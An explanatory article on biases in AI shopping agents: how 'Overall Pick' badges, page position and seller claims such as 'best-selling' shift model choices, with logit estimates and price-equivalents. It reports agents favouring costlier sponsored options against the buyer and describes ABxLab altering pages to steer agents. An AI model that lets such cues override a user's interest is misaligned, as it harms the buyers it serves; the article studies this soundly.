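# Human-like decision biases in language models: popularity, social proof and the "Overall Pick" effect

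## Shortcuts, social proof and how a language model learns to choose

Large language models are programs that produce text one piece at a time. Companies now build them into agents that can search a shop, compare the listings and put something in the basket. When such a model chooses between products, answers or songs, it tends to favour an option that carries an endorsement, that many people have already chosen, or that is famous, much as people do. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods from the psychology of human choice to measure these tendencies in models and find out where they come from.

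*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a mock online shop. In one task, the agent is told to find a good stapler for somebody who has named no particular requirements, using its best judgement about what would suit a typical person. It receives a picture of a results page with eight staplers in two rows of four, each with a price, an average rating and a number of reviews. One also carries an Overall Pick badge, which a shopping platform uses to endorse a listing without giving a reason. The study assigned the badges at random, but the three models it tested were still much more likely to choose a product that had one.

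Whether that counts as a mistake is less obvious than it looks.

### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a shortcut for deciding that uses only part of the available information. "Take the one most people take" and "take the one with the badge" are both heuristics. The standard account is *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman held that such shortcuts save effort and usually work but lead to systematic and predictable errors. Their first example is judging an object's distance by how clear it looks. Distant objects usually look blurred, so the rule mostly works, but people overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on very clear ones.

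Those errors have a direction, which makes them biases rather than random slips. A bias is a systematic shift in choices caused by something that should matter less, or not at all, for the goal at hand. A preference for the badged stapler is therefore a bias only if the badge deserves less weight than the agent gives it, and somebody has to establish that separately.

In *Why Heuristics Work* (2008), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that shortcuts are not always second best. One of his examples is splitting savings equally among the funds on offer. Twelve optimising methods failed to beat this rule across seven investment problems. Those methods were fitted to ten years of past data, including its noise, whereas the equal split estimates nothing and so cannot overfit. With 50 assets, the optimising methods would need 500 years of data to outperform it.

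His other example is more relevant to badges. Many people follow the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it". In the United States, where people must register to become organ donors, 28% were potential donors, compared with 99.9% in France, where everyone is a donor unless they opt out. Gigerenzer explains that people in both countries used the same shortcut under different laws. Similarly, how well an agent does by always choosing the badged stapler depends on who awards the badge and for what.

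### Social proof and one arbitrary vote

Social proof means treating other people's choices or approval as a reason to choose the same. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularized the term in his book *Influence* (1984) as one of six principles of persuasion. Knowledge@WPCarey (2007), a publication of Cialdini's university, describes it as using "the many" to influence the few. The usual explanation is that people who are unsure what to do assume that others know more.

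The effect is hard to measure outside a laboratory because a comment with a high score may deserve it. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) reported an experiment that avoided this problem on a social news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, according to MIT News, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, so the changes were unrelated to the comments' quality. One arbitrary upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment favourably. This advantage accumulated, and final ratings were 25% higher on average.

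An arbitrary downvote had no net effect, because some readers added downvotes while others voted up to correct it. Herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news. Taylor (2013), one of the experimenters, concluded in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that a high rating does not necessarily imply high quality. The experimenters also checked whether the extra vote had merely attracted more generous voters. They found little sign of that, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

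The size and even the direction of these effects vary from place to place. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit. A random upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but did not reliably raise those of comments. Downvotes had a lasting effect there, lowering the scores of posts by about 5% and comments by 37%. Reddit also ranks by score, so an extra upvote moves an item to a more visible spot as well as raising the number beside it, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. The same problem arises in any study of shopping agents in which the badged product also sits at the top of the page, which is why Allouah and colleagues shuffled positions and badges independently.

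The human benchmark is loose because the effect of a single unearned vote depends on the site and the kind of item. Such a vote can move people by a quarter, by a tenth, or hardly at all.

### A badge, a sales figure and a famous name

Much of the writing on models and popularity treats three influences as one, though they need different experiments. The Overall Pick badge is a platform's endorsement, which may be based on sales, returns or the platform's own profit margin. The label alone doesn't show which, so a reader can't tell whether the platform considered what buyers did.

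A popularity cue is information shown to the model about what other people chose, such as "4,000 people bought this last month." Counts of reviews or recommendations are also popularity cues. An average star rating is a mixed case because it reflects other people's approval but is also evidence about the product. A sales claim written by the seller is weaker evidence than a count kept by the shop, even if the wording is identical.

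Popularity bias in a language model is a preference for well-known items when the prompt contains no information about their popularity. This preference must come from what the model learned in training. Researchers can test the effect of a badge or a sales figure by adding or deleting it and seeing how the model's choice changes. They can't remove a brand's fame from a trained model so easily, so they have to work around it, for instance by inventing names or by comparing items whose popularity they know from other sources.

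Fame can be useful evidence too. One of the mental tools Gigerenzer describes is the recognition heuristic, in which a person favours the only option whose name they know. He adds that people appear to check whether the heuristic suits the case, and can choose not to use it when they know something that contradicts it.

### When following others is a mistake

Suppose that one of two staplers is better, and that a buyer who examines both has a 60% chance of picking it. Ten buyers have all taken stapler A. If they decided independently, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the probability that A is better is about 98%. If the first buyer decided and the other nine copied, the ten purchases provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability is 60%. The page shows the same tally in both cases, but following it is sensible in the first and nearly pointless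 in the second, where an early accident could have determined all the later choices. Economists call such a run of copied choices a cascade.

A large badge effect therefore does not prove that a model is making an error. The mock shop assigned the badge at random, but the prompt did not reveal this, and on a real site an endorsement might well carry information. Showing bias requires further evidence, for example that the model pays more for the badge than the information could be worth to the buyer, keeps following it after the prompt has explained that it means nothing, or lets it override facts on the same page that better answer the buyer's question.

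*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) distinguishes between copying a preference and copying a choice that doesn't reveal one. If people prefer one of two currencies of equal value, a model that follows them need not be irrational, since they may have reasons that the prompt leaves out. But if someone takes two US dollars over one yen, that choice shows almost nothing about how they would compare one dollar with one yen. A model that favours dollars because of it has mistaken the choice for evidence that people prefer dollars.

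Aral, who ran the upvote experiment with Muchnik and Taylor, took a similar view of human crowds. He told MIT News that people should understand how crowd-based opinion works before relying on it, not that they should do away with it.

### How a language model comes to choose

Training adjusts the billions of numbers in a language model, called its weights. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes the network as computing a probability for every potential next word, given the words before it. The training text includes shop pages, best-seller lists, forum advice and a great deal of psychology. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions better match what people wrote, and people write more about famous products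 than obscure ones.

Given the question "Which stapler should I buy?", a language model that has only been pretrained may continue with more questions, because web pages often do. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on example requests and answers, teaches it to answer instead. Preference training usually follows, often in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If the raters prefer confident recommendations of brands they know, the language model can learn that preference at this stage even if it didn't learn it in pretraining.

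Unlike training, a badge or a sales figure in the prompt changes the model's output probabilities for that one request without changing its weights. The size of the effect depends on what the model learned in training.

The last step is to turn probabilities into a choice. For each possible next piece of text the model computes a score $z_i$, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how sharply the scores translate into chances:

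$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws one piece at random with these chances, which is called "sampling". If the name of a badged stapler scores one unit higher than the name of the only alternative, the model picks the badged one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 81% of the time at 0.7. As the temperature approaches 0, that share approaches 100%. A model that picks the badged product in every run at temperature 0 may therefore have only a slight preference for it.

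Temperature also affects how to interpret a sample size. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran their models at a temperature of 0.7 and treated each fresh session like a separate participant in a human experiment. That is a fair way to estimate how often a model gives each answer. But a hundred sessions with one model all draw from the same weights, so they don't show how another model would behave.

### What would show that the habit came from people

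Psychologists were testing language models with their experiments well before anyone used the models to shop. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 12 short problems from the psychology literature, at temperature 0. GPT-3 got six right, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make. In the best-known problem, most people read a description of a politically active woman named Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. GPT-3 made the same mistake. Binz and Schulz counted all 12 answers as human-like. That count is generous because they included every correct answer, even on two problems that most people get wrong.

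The researchers themselves doubted the result. The problems are famous, so GPT-3's training text probably included them or close variants. Small changes to a problem could also make its answers wrong. In a well-known card puzzle, GPT-3 went from a right answer to a wrong one when the same four cards were listed in a different order. A model can evidently reproduce the answer to an experiment, including a biased answer, without having the tendency the experiment was designed to detect.

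Binz and Schulz therefore switched to new tasks generated by a program. On choices between gambles, GPT-3 showed three of six classic human biases, including a preference for guaranteed outcomes over slightly better risky ones. In another task, it saw a few results from each of two options before choosing, and it strongly favored the option it had seen more often, even without good reason. People show a similar tendency to repeat in many situations, though not in this task. Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's tendency came partly from next-word prediction, because a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again. If they are right, a model can learn to behave as if it were following the crowd just from the statistics of repetition in text.

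The same problem of interpretation remains for the models that have replaced GPT-3. Allouah and colleagues note that their shopping agents, like people, favor endorsed products and products in the top row. They also warn that the human studies used different designs, and that the size of the response varies so much between models that most or all of them must be far from human in this respect. The shared direction of these preferences fits inheritance from people, but it fits equally well with a model that treats a badge as reasonable evidence, as a sensible agent with no human training might.

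Better evidence comes from changing the human data in a model's training or prompt and checking whether the model's choices change too. Researchers can train two copies of a model that differ only in one training stage, or in one set of human ratings, and compare their biases. They can also reverse the prompt's description of people's behaviour, ideally using behaviour that carries no information, so a model that follows it cannot be making a sound inference.

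## The "Overall Pick" effect in AI shopping agents

The stapler task belongs to a test environment called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). Allouah and colleagues built it from a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, and a small web shop whose labels and prices they control. Shopping agents are already on the market. Amazon's Buy for Me, for instance, completes purchases from outside merchants at a customer's request, and tens of millions of products are eligible for it, as Guo, Xu and Zhang report in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026). They study how shopping agents would affect prices, and they assume in their mathematical model that an agent always picks the best product for the buyer. With ACES, researchers can observe directly what agents respond to in practice.

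### Inside the mock shop

In each run, the agent opens the shop, takes a screenshot of the results page, explains its reasons and puts one product in the cart. It can't open a product page or scroll to more results, so it has to choose from the screenshot alone. Allouah and colleagues left out browsing because a web agent that buys the wrong thing may simply have failed to scroll. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which they judged too slow for a service with a customer waiting.

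The shop stocks eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight real Amazon listings in each. A program generated 500 scenarios for each category. In each scenario, it shuffled the listings' positions and labeled one to four of them Sponsored and one of the rest Overall Pick. It gave a listing with neither label a scarcity notice, such as "Only 3 Remaining". It also multiplied each price by a random factor, which fell between 0.74 and 1.35 about two-thirds of the time, and varied the review counts much more widely. It moved ratings up or down by as much as 80% of their distance from five stars, so a 4.5-star product could end up between 4.1 and 4.9.

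The same lamp therefore has the badge in only some scenarios. Because price, rating, reviews and position also vary independently, the researchers could use the nearly 4,000 choices per model to estimate how much the badge itself affects what a model picks.

### From a coefficient to a market share

They did so with a conditional logit, a statistical model in which each product has a score and its chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of that score. For product $j$ the score is

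$$U_j = \beta_{\text{badge}}\,\text{badge}_j + \beta_{\text{price}}\ln(\text{price}_j) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_j + \beta_{\text{reviews}}\ln(\text{reviews}_j) + \dots + \theta_j$$

and the chance that the agent picks it from the eight is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

The badge term is 1 if the product has the Overall Pick badge and 0 if not. The dots stand for position and the two other labels. The last term, $\theta_j$, covers everything else that makes a product attractive, such as its brand or its picture. The formula has the same form as the one that converts a language model's scores into probabilities for the next word, but these scores are the researchers' summary of many finished choices and need not correspond to anything inside the agent.

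For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge coefficient is 1.060. Since $e^{1.060}$ is 2.89, the badge multiplies the odds of a purchase by 2.89, where odds means the chance that the agent buys the product divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a lamp has a 10% share without the badge. With it, the share becomes

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi e^{\beta}}{1-\pi+\pi e^{\beta}} = \frac{0.1 \times 2.89}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 2.89} = 0.243$$

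or 24.3%. The same lamp would reach 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sampling error is modest: the standard error for Claude Sonnet 4 puts its figure between roughly 22% and 27%.

The size of the gain depends on the product's starting share, which is 10% here. The same multiplier of 2.89 raises a 1% share to only 2.8% and a 50% share to 74%. The formula also assumes that every rival loses the same fraction of its share, here about 16%, however closely it resembles the badged lamp. Real substitution is rarely so even. The 24.3% figure is a good average over many pages, but it doesn't reliably predict the share on any particular page.

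### What the badge is worth

The same coefficients give the badge a price. A seller who gains the badge and multiplies the price by $\lambda$ leaves the product's score unchanged if

$$\beta_{\text{badge}} + \beta_{\text{price}}\ln\lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta_{\text{badge}}/\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient is −1.623, which gives $e^{1.060/1.623}$, or 1.92. A seller whose product gained the badge could therefore charge 92% more and sell as often as before. This price headroom is a form of price-equivalent, since an agent choosing between a $25 tube of toothpaste with the badge and the same tube at $13 without it would pick each half the time.

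The division also cancels the effect of how consistently a model chooses. Greater consistency increases all of a model's coefficients by a common factor, so a large badge coefficient may reflect consistency as much as trust in badges. For this reason, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, notes that raw logit coefficients are not comparable across models or temperatures. Dividing by the rating or review coefficient instead of the price coefficient shows how many stars or extra reviews the badge can replace.

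| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge coefficient | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| A 10% share becomes | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price headroom | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Equivalent rise in rating (stars) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Equivalent multiple of reviews | 13 | 3 | 44 |

For GPT-4.1, the "Overall Pick" badge has the same effect as a rating increase of 0.1 stars. This equivalent is small mostly because the model is so sensitive to ratings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge has the same effect as having 44 times as many reviews.

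These conversions rely on sparse data. Fewer than one in fifty listings in the experiment had a price increase of 92% or more, so the estimated headroom depends on the logit curve holding at prices the agents rarely saw. The coefficients also pool all eight categories, and a badge probably doesn't justify the same percentage premium on a washing machine as on toilet paper. The models were still sensitive to price, so indifference to money doesn't explain the result. Allouah and colleagues estimated the models' price elasticities at between −1.6 and −2.2, meaning that a 1% price rise reduces sales of a product with a small share by about 2%. Estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands are broadly similar.

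### Advertisements, scarcity and the place on the page

Not every label made the agents more likely to choose a product. A Sponsored tag lowered a 10% share to 8.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This comparison holds position fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of a better position, which is usually what advertisers pay for. The scarcity notice, "Only 3 Remaining", had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and lowered a 10% share to about 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these models don't seem to respond to every sales tactic that works on people.

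The agent in ACES works only for the buyer, and its bias against advertising may not hold when a platform's incentives conflict with the user's. In a flight-booking study from Princeton and the University of Washington that set up such a conflict, 15 of 23 models favoured a costlier sponsored option in more than half of cases, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026).

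All three models preferred the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. If eight identical products filled the page, an unbiased agent would pick each position 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 is estimated to pick the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and each of the two middle places in the top row about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 would pick the top left corner 37% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the right-hand side and was much less affected by row. In price terms, moving up a row was worth 113% to Claude Sonnet 4 and 91% to GPT-4.1, more than the badge in both cases, but only 17% to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

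Position is much harder to defend than the badge as evidence of a product's quality. A real shop may rank good products first, which could justify favouring the top row, but there is no obvious reason why products in the second column should be better than those in the first. A model whose choices depend on the column is making some mistakes when choosing staplers, which gives us less reason to assume that it responds sensibly to the badge.

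Position matters less with other models and more reasoning. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared them with field data on people. The agents searched more widely than human shoppers, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a listing less than it did for people. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected their final choices mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort. Allouah and colleagues tested models without reasoning, so their figures probably overstate how much position would affect an agent that reasons more, and the same may be true of their figures for the badge.

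### Text lists and model updates

Many shops may send agents structured text instead of screenshots, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain list of eight products and no images. The badge effect grew, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a bright label catching the model's attention in a picture. The badge raised a product's selection rate from 10% to 58.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 55.6% with GPT-4.1 and, in a smaller set of runs, 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

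Consistency doesn't explain much of this, because price headroom, which cancels out consistency, also rises, to about 168%, 178% and 253%. One plausible explanation is that the text version turns the badge into a separate true-or-false field for every product, which is hard to overlook. Another is that the list instructions make the model give the product's number before a brief reason, so it commits to a choice before writing any comparison, whereas the screenshot instructions make it explain its reasoning before it buys. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

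Model updates also made the results unstable. When the researchers repeated the screenshot experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first round, the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficient for the top row had nearly doubled, and its badge coefficient had risen from 1.897 to 2.183, enough to lift the badged lamp from 42.6% to almost 50%.

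An earlier update, from the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release, had been more disruptive. The preview had a slight bias towards the bottom row, while the release had a clear bias towards the top. One Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and the most popular toilet paper switched from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The catalogue had not changed, so a seller would have found no cause for these shifts in the shop.

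All of these models date from 2025. For the December 2025 revision of the study, Allouah and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A platform endorsement still significantly raised a product's chance of selection, and the Sponsored tag still reduced it. Other groups, using different methods, have also found that agents are easy to steer. The MIT Media Lab built ABxLab, which intercepts a web page before it reaches the agent and alters a price, a rating or a line of persuasive text. Its researchers ran more than 80,000 experiments on 17 agents. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) summarizes the results as large and predictable shifts in choice. The direction of the badge effect has therefore held across one change of model generation, but its size has varied so much between models and formats that the 2025 percentages can't be assumed to apply to newer agents.

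### How informative a badge would have to be

One could argue that it is unfair to call the agents' preference for endorsed products a bias, because an endorsement is evidence of quality. Shops have data that buyers lack, including returns and complaints, and a shop that endorses bad products will lose customers. On this view, a sensible buyer who knows nothing else about staplers should lean towards the endorsed one.

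Random assignment can't refute that. It shows that the badge caused the extra purchases, because the badged and unbadged versions of a lamp are alike on average in everything else. But the agents did not know that the badges were random, so they may have reasoned well from false information, like a diner who trusts a forged hygiene certificate in a restaurant window.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, says how good a badge has to be. In terms of odds,

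$$\frac{P(\text{best}\mid\text{badge})}{P(\text{not best}\mid\text{badge})} = \frac{P(\text{badge}\mid\text{best})}{P(\text{badge}\mid\text{not best})} \times \frac{P(\text{best})}{P(\text{not best})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the badge appears on the best product than on one that isn't the best. Someone who gives a lamp a 10% chance of being the best on the page, and raises this to 24.3% after seeing the badge, is assuming a likelihood ratio of 2.89.

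Suppose a shop badges exactly one of eight listings. It finds the best one with probability $h$, and otherwise badges one of the other seven at random. The likelihood ratio is then $h$ divided by $(1-h)/7$, or $7h/(1-h)$. To reach 2.89, the shop has to find the best product 29% of the time. Matching GPT-4.1's shift requires 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's requires 49%. Choosing at random would find the best product 12.5% of the time. At first sight, a fairly inaccurate badge would therefore justify the shifts that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed with the screenshots. The shifts with the text list would require the shop to find the best product between 62% and 77% of the time.

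But the badge has to give the agent this much new information. The logit estimates the badge's effect with price, rating and review count held fixed, and the agent can see all three. If the shop computes its badge from the same three numbers, a buyer who has already weighed them learns nothing more from the badge, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and giving the badge extra weight would count the same evidence twice.

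Real badges seem to largely repeat information that shoppers can already see on the page. An algorithm assigns Amazon's Overall Pick label without human experts, according to SlashGear's *Can You Rely On Amazon's 'Overall Pick' When Shopping Online?*. Lill, Gallitz and colleagues (2026), in *How Platform Endorsement Shapes Consumer Search and Choice in Online Retail*, tracked more than 200,000 Amazon search results over 50 days and found that endorsements went disproportionately to products with lower prices and higher ratings. They also went disproportionately to products that Amazon itself sells or ships, which may mean more reliable delivery or more revenue for Amazon. Bansal, Banerjee and Chakraborty (2023), in *These Deals Won't Last!*, found that some highly rated products had no badges while some lower-quality ones did, and could not establish how shopping platforms assign them.

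The badge may still reflect information the agent can't see, and double counting isn't always harmful for an agent that weighs the visible facts badly. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues showed the models eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of the inferior listings 28.7% of the time. When models failed tests of this kind, they sometimes dismissed the better offer as a display error. An agent with that weakness might do better by deferring to a competent shop than by trusting its own comparison, much as Gigerenzer would predict.

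### Why choice odds are not belief odds

A deeper problem with the calculation above is that it treated a change in how often the agent buys a product as a change in the probability it assigns to that product being the best. The two match only if the agent buys each product with a frequency equal to that probability, and few sensible buyers do this. A buyer who thinks stapler A has a 51% chance of being better than stapler B should buy A every time. If a badge on B then raises B's chance from 49% to 51.4%, the same buyer should buy B every time. The badge has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, but it raises B's share of purchases from zero to 100%.

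The temperature setting can create the same illusion. In a simple case where halving the temperature doubles every coefficient in the logit, the badge would multiply the odds by 8.3 instead of 2.89, though the agent would weigh it the same against everything else. Conversely, a very erratic agent could weigh badges heavily and still shift its purchases only slightly.

Price headroom avoids this difficulty and sets a harder test. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficients imply that a $10 stapler is as attractive at $19.20 with the badge as at $10 without it. That premium is justified only if the badge raises the stapler's expected value to the buyer by at least $9.20. Suppose a good stapler is worth $25 to the buyer, a poor one is worth $10, and the two are equally likely. The stapler is then worth $17.50 on average without the badge. Even a badge that was never wrong could raise that to $25 at most,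 a gain of $7.50, so no endorsement could justify the premium.

The choice could be justified for a buyer who values a good stapler at $40 and a poor one at nothing, if the badge raised the chance of getting a good one from 50% to 73%. That requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But the prompt in ACES describes only "a typical person" with no stated requirements, and it seems unlikely that a typical person would value a good stapler at $40 more than a poor one. This argument relies on plausible values and isn't proof, but it is stronger evidence against the agents than the odds are.

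The strongest evidence that some of these agents misjudge the badge is that they disagree about its value. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the same kind of badge in the same shop, for the same imaginary buyer, and one valued it at a 65% premium and the other at 138%. They may rely on different assumptions about how shops award badges, so each could be reasoning consistently, but they can't both be right. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test with Amazon sellers, in which the models varied considerably in how much weight they gave to price, ratings and reviews.

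The gap between formats is harder to justify because it occurs within a single model. A badge is no better a guide to quality when it appears as text. Without product photos, the agent has less information and should give the badge somewhat more weight, but the headroom nearly tripled for GPT-4.1. Mentioning that the user is price-sensitive nearly eliminated the badge effect in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, even though people on a budget also care whether a product works.

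The published logit estimates a single coefficient for the badge, so it does not compare the badge's effect on good and bad listings. The program placed badges without regard to price or rating, and some landed on expensive, poorly rated products, where a careful buyer would begin to doubt the shop's judgement. Estimating separate coefficients for good and bad listings would show whether the agents check an endorsement against the product's price and rating.

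### How human shoppers respond to badges

People also buy more of what a platform endorses, for which Allouah and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Lill, Gallitz, Stich and Spann. A 2026 study by Lill and colleagues includes an experiment as well as the audit of Amazon. Participants shopped on live Amazon pages through a browser extension that could display the "Amazon's Choice" badge, hide it or move it to another product.

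Products with the badge were 11.6 percentage points more likely to be added to the cart than products without it, according to 190 Research Blog's *The Power of the Badge*. When the researchers hid or moved the badge, 42% of this advantage remained, because the badged products were already cheaper, better rated and higher on the page. The badge accounts for the rest, roughly 7 points. Lill and colleagues stress that their estimates are uncertain, because shoppers were also responding to search rank and to whether Amazon Prime covered the delivery.

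*One Badge, Many Winners*, by Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht, describes a much larger experiment, a 27-day trial with 598,772 users of an online marketplace for freelance services. An algorithm selected about 1.2% of the services for endorsement, using their price, average rating and number of completed orders. The platform showed a badge on these services to a random group of users and hid it from the rest. The badge increased clicks on the endorsed services by 25% and orders by 40.6%.

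When few visitors buy something, the odds and the probability of a purchase rise by almost the same factor, so the human result corresponds to an odds multiplier of about 1.4. The agents' multipliers with screenshots ranged from 2.2 to 6.7. The tasks differ too much to conclude that the agents are several times more susceptible than people. People hiring a freelancer can leave without ordering, and many probably never notice the badge, whereas the agent has to buy one of eight products and is told to examine the whole page. Some of the difference may therefore arise because agents read labels that people skip.

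The freelance trial also shows a weakness in using endorsements as evidence. The algorithm that awarded the badge took completed orders into account, and the badge increased orders. A service that narrowly won the badge would therefore get more orders, which would make it more likely to keep the badge. Over time, the badge would partly reflect its own effect on earlier buyers. An agent that responds to the badge more strongly than people do would speed this up.

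Among human buyers, orders for services without a badge rose by 2.2%, apparently because the endorsements improved users' opinion of the whole marketplace. These services accounted for two-thirds of the additional orders, and only those shown near an endorsed service lost orders. ACES cannot detect an overall increase like this. The agent in its mock shop always buys exactly one product, so a badge can only shift sales from one listing to another.

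## What claims about other buyers are worth to a model

Unlike the Overall Pick badge, a claim such as "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" gives a reason to prefer the product, though the seller may have written it. When a strong claim of this kind is added to one of two matched products, the rate at which a model picks that product is always close to 100%, so the rate tells us little about the size of the claim's effect.

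A simple logit shows why. Suppose a claim adds $\delta$ to a product's score, and each percentage point of extra price subtracts $\lambda$. If the product costs $g$ percent more than an otherwise identical rival, the chance that the model picks it is

$$P(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\delta - \lambda g)}}$$

At equal prices, a model picks the product 99.3% of the time if $\delta$ is 5 and 99.995% of the time if $\delta$ is 10. In 144 trials, the product with the weaker claim would lose about once and the other probably never, so the counts would be nearly the same even though one claim is twice as strong. Raising the product's price makes the difference visible. A claim's price-equivalent is $\delta/\lambda$, the premium at which the model picks the product half the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the price-equivalent is 10% for the weaker claim and 20% for the stronger one. Felix Buecheler, Gerardo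 Berbeglia and Mingyu Guo measured price-equivalents for a range of sales claims and other cues in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, published in October 2026.

### Raising the price until the claim stops working

The researchers wrote listings for six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The two products in a pair had the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and their descriptions were similar in length and wording. In each pair, one description ended with an extra sentence, such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." The researchers told the model that a customer wanted to buy the item and asked it to recommend the left or right option in one word.

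The researchers then tested the product with the claim at eight price levels, from no premium to 26%. At each level they ran 24 trials per pair, with the claim equally often on either product and in either position. Each claim took 1,152 trials (6 pairs × 8 price levels × 24 trials), and the whole audit took 113,472 trials with seven language models. They estimated the price-equivalent by drawing a straight line between the two price levels on either side of a 50% share, so the result doesn't depend on the logit being correct.

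At equal prices, GPT-4o recommended the headphones with the 10,000-customer claim in all 144 trials, and it preferred them until they cost 12.9% more than the others, or about $17 on a $130 item. It also picked the product with an irrelevant sentence, "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing," in 99% of equal-price trials, but only until the premium reached 2.0%, or $2.60. Equal-price trials alone would therefore have made the serial number seem almost as persuasive as the 10,000 customers.

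Having an extra sentence explains little of the 12.9%, since the claim was still worth 10.6% when the rival product had a neutral sentence of matched length. The exact figure is uncertain, though. It ranged from 10.0% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and the average ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% across four ways of phrasing the request.

### From "a popular choice" to the best-seller

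For GPT-4o, "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% on headphones, and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth 1.3%. The best-seller claim with 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, and "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers" was worth 21.4%. The figures for coffee machines were nearly the same, at 1.1%, 1.8%, 15.0% and 21.4%.

The tenfold jump in the middle could come from the larger number or from the word "best-selling", since both changed at once. The listings suggest that the word caused much of the jump. In the study's sample prompt, each pair of headphones already has 4,400 ratings, so a careful reader knows that thousands of people have bought both. "Over 1,000 customers" adds nothing to that, so GPT-4o was right to give it almost no weight, and even 10,000 buyers would hardly be surprising.

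*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a best-seller claim and a purchase count separately in its ABxLab experiments. Averaged across 17 models, "This product is a best seller!" had a larger effect than a claim of more than 50,000 purchases.

Whether "Our best-selling model" justifies a 13% premium depends partly on whether the shop or the manufacturer wrote it, which is unclear from the prompt. The shop would mean that the product outsells the rival on the same page, but the manufacturer would mean only that it outsells the company's other headphones, and the rival may be more popular.

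One of the audit's tests separates the effect of a claim's wording from the information it carries. One product carried the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both sentences describe the same behaviour, yet GPT-4o accepted a premium of 22.3%, or $29 on a $130 item, for the product that buyers "keep". Mentioning returns may hint at a problem, but it is hard to see how that hint could be worth $29.

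GPT-4o treated "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers" as equivalent. The effect of an expert recommendation depended on its relevance to the product. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, where "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%.

### Suggestible, or indifferent to price?

The same sentences had very different price-equivalents for other models. The first column of figures in this table comes from a control in which the two products were identical, neither had a claim, and one cost 10% more. The remaining columns show price-equivalents for headphones, in percent.

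| Model | Share picking the dearer twin | Over 1,000 customers | Best-selling, 10,000 | #1, 100,000 | Audio experts | "9 out of 10 keep it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1.3 | 12.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 0.4 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 1.0 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
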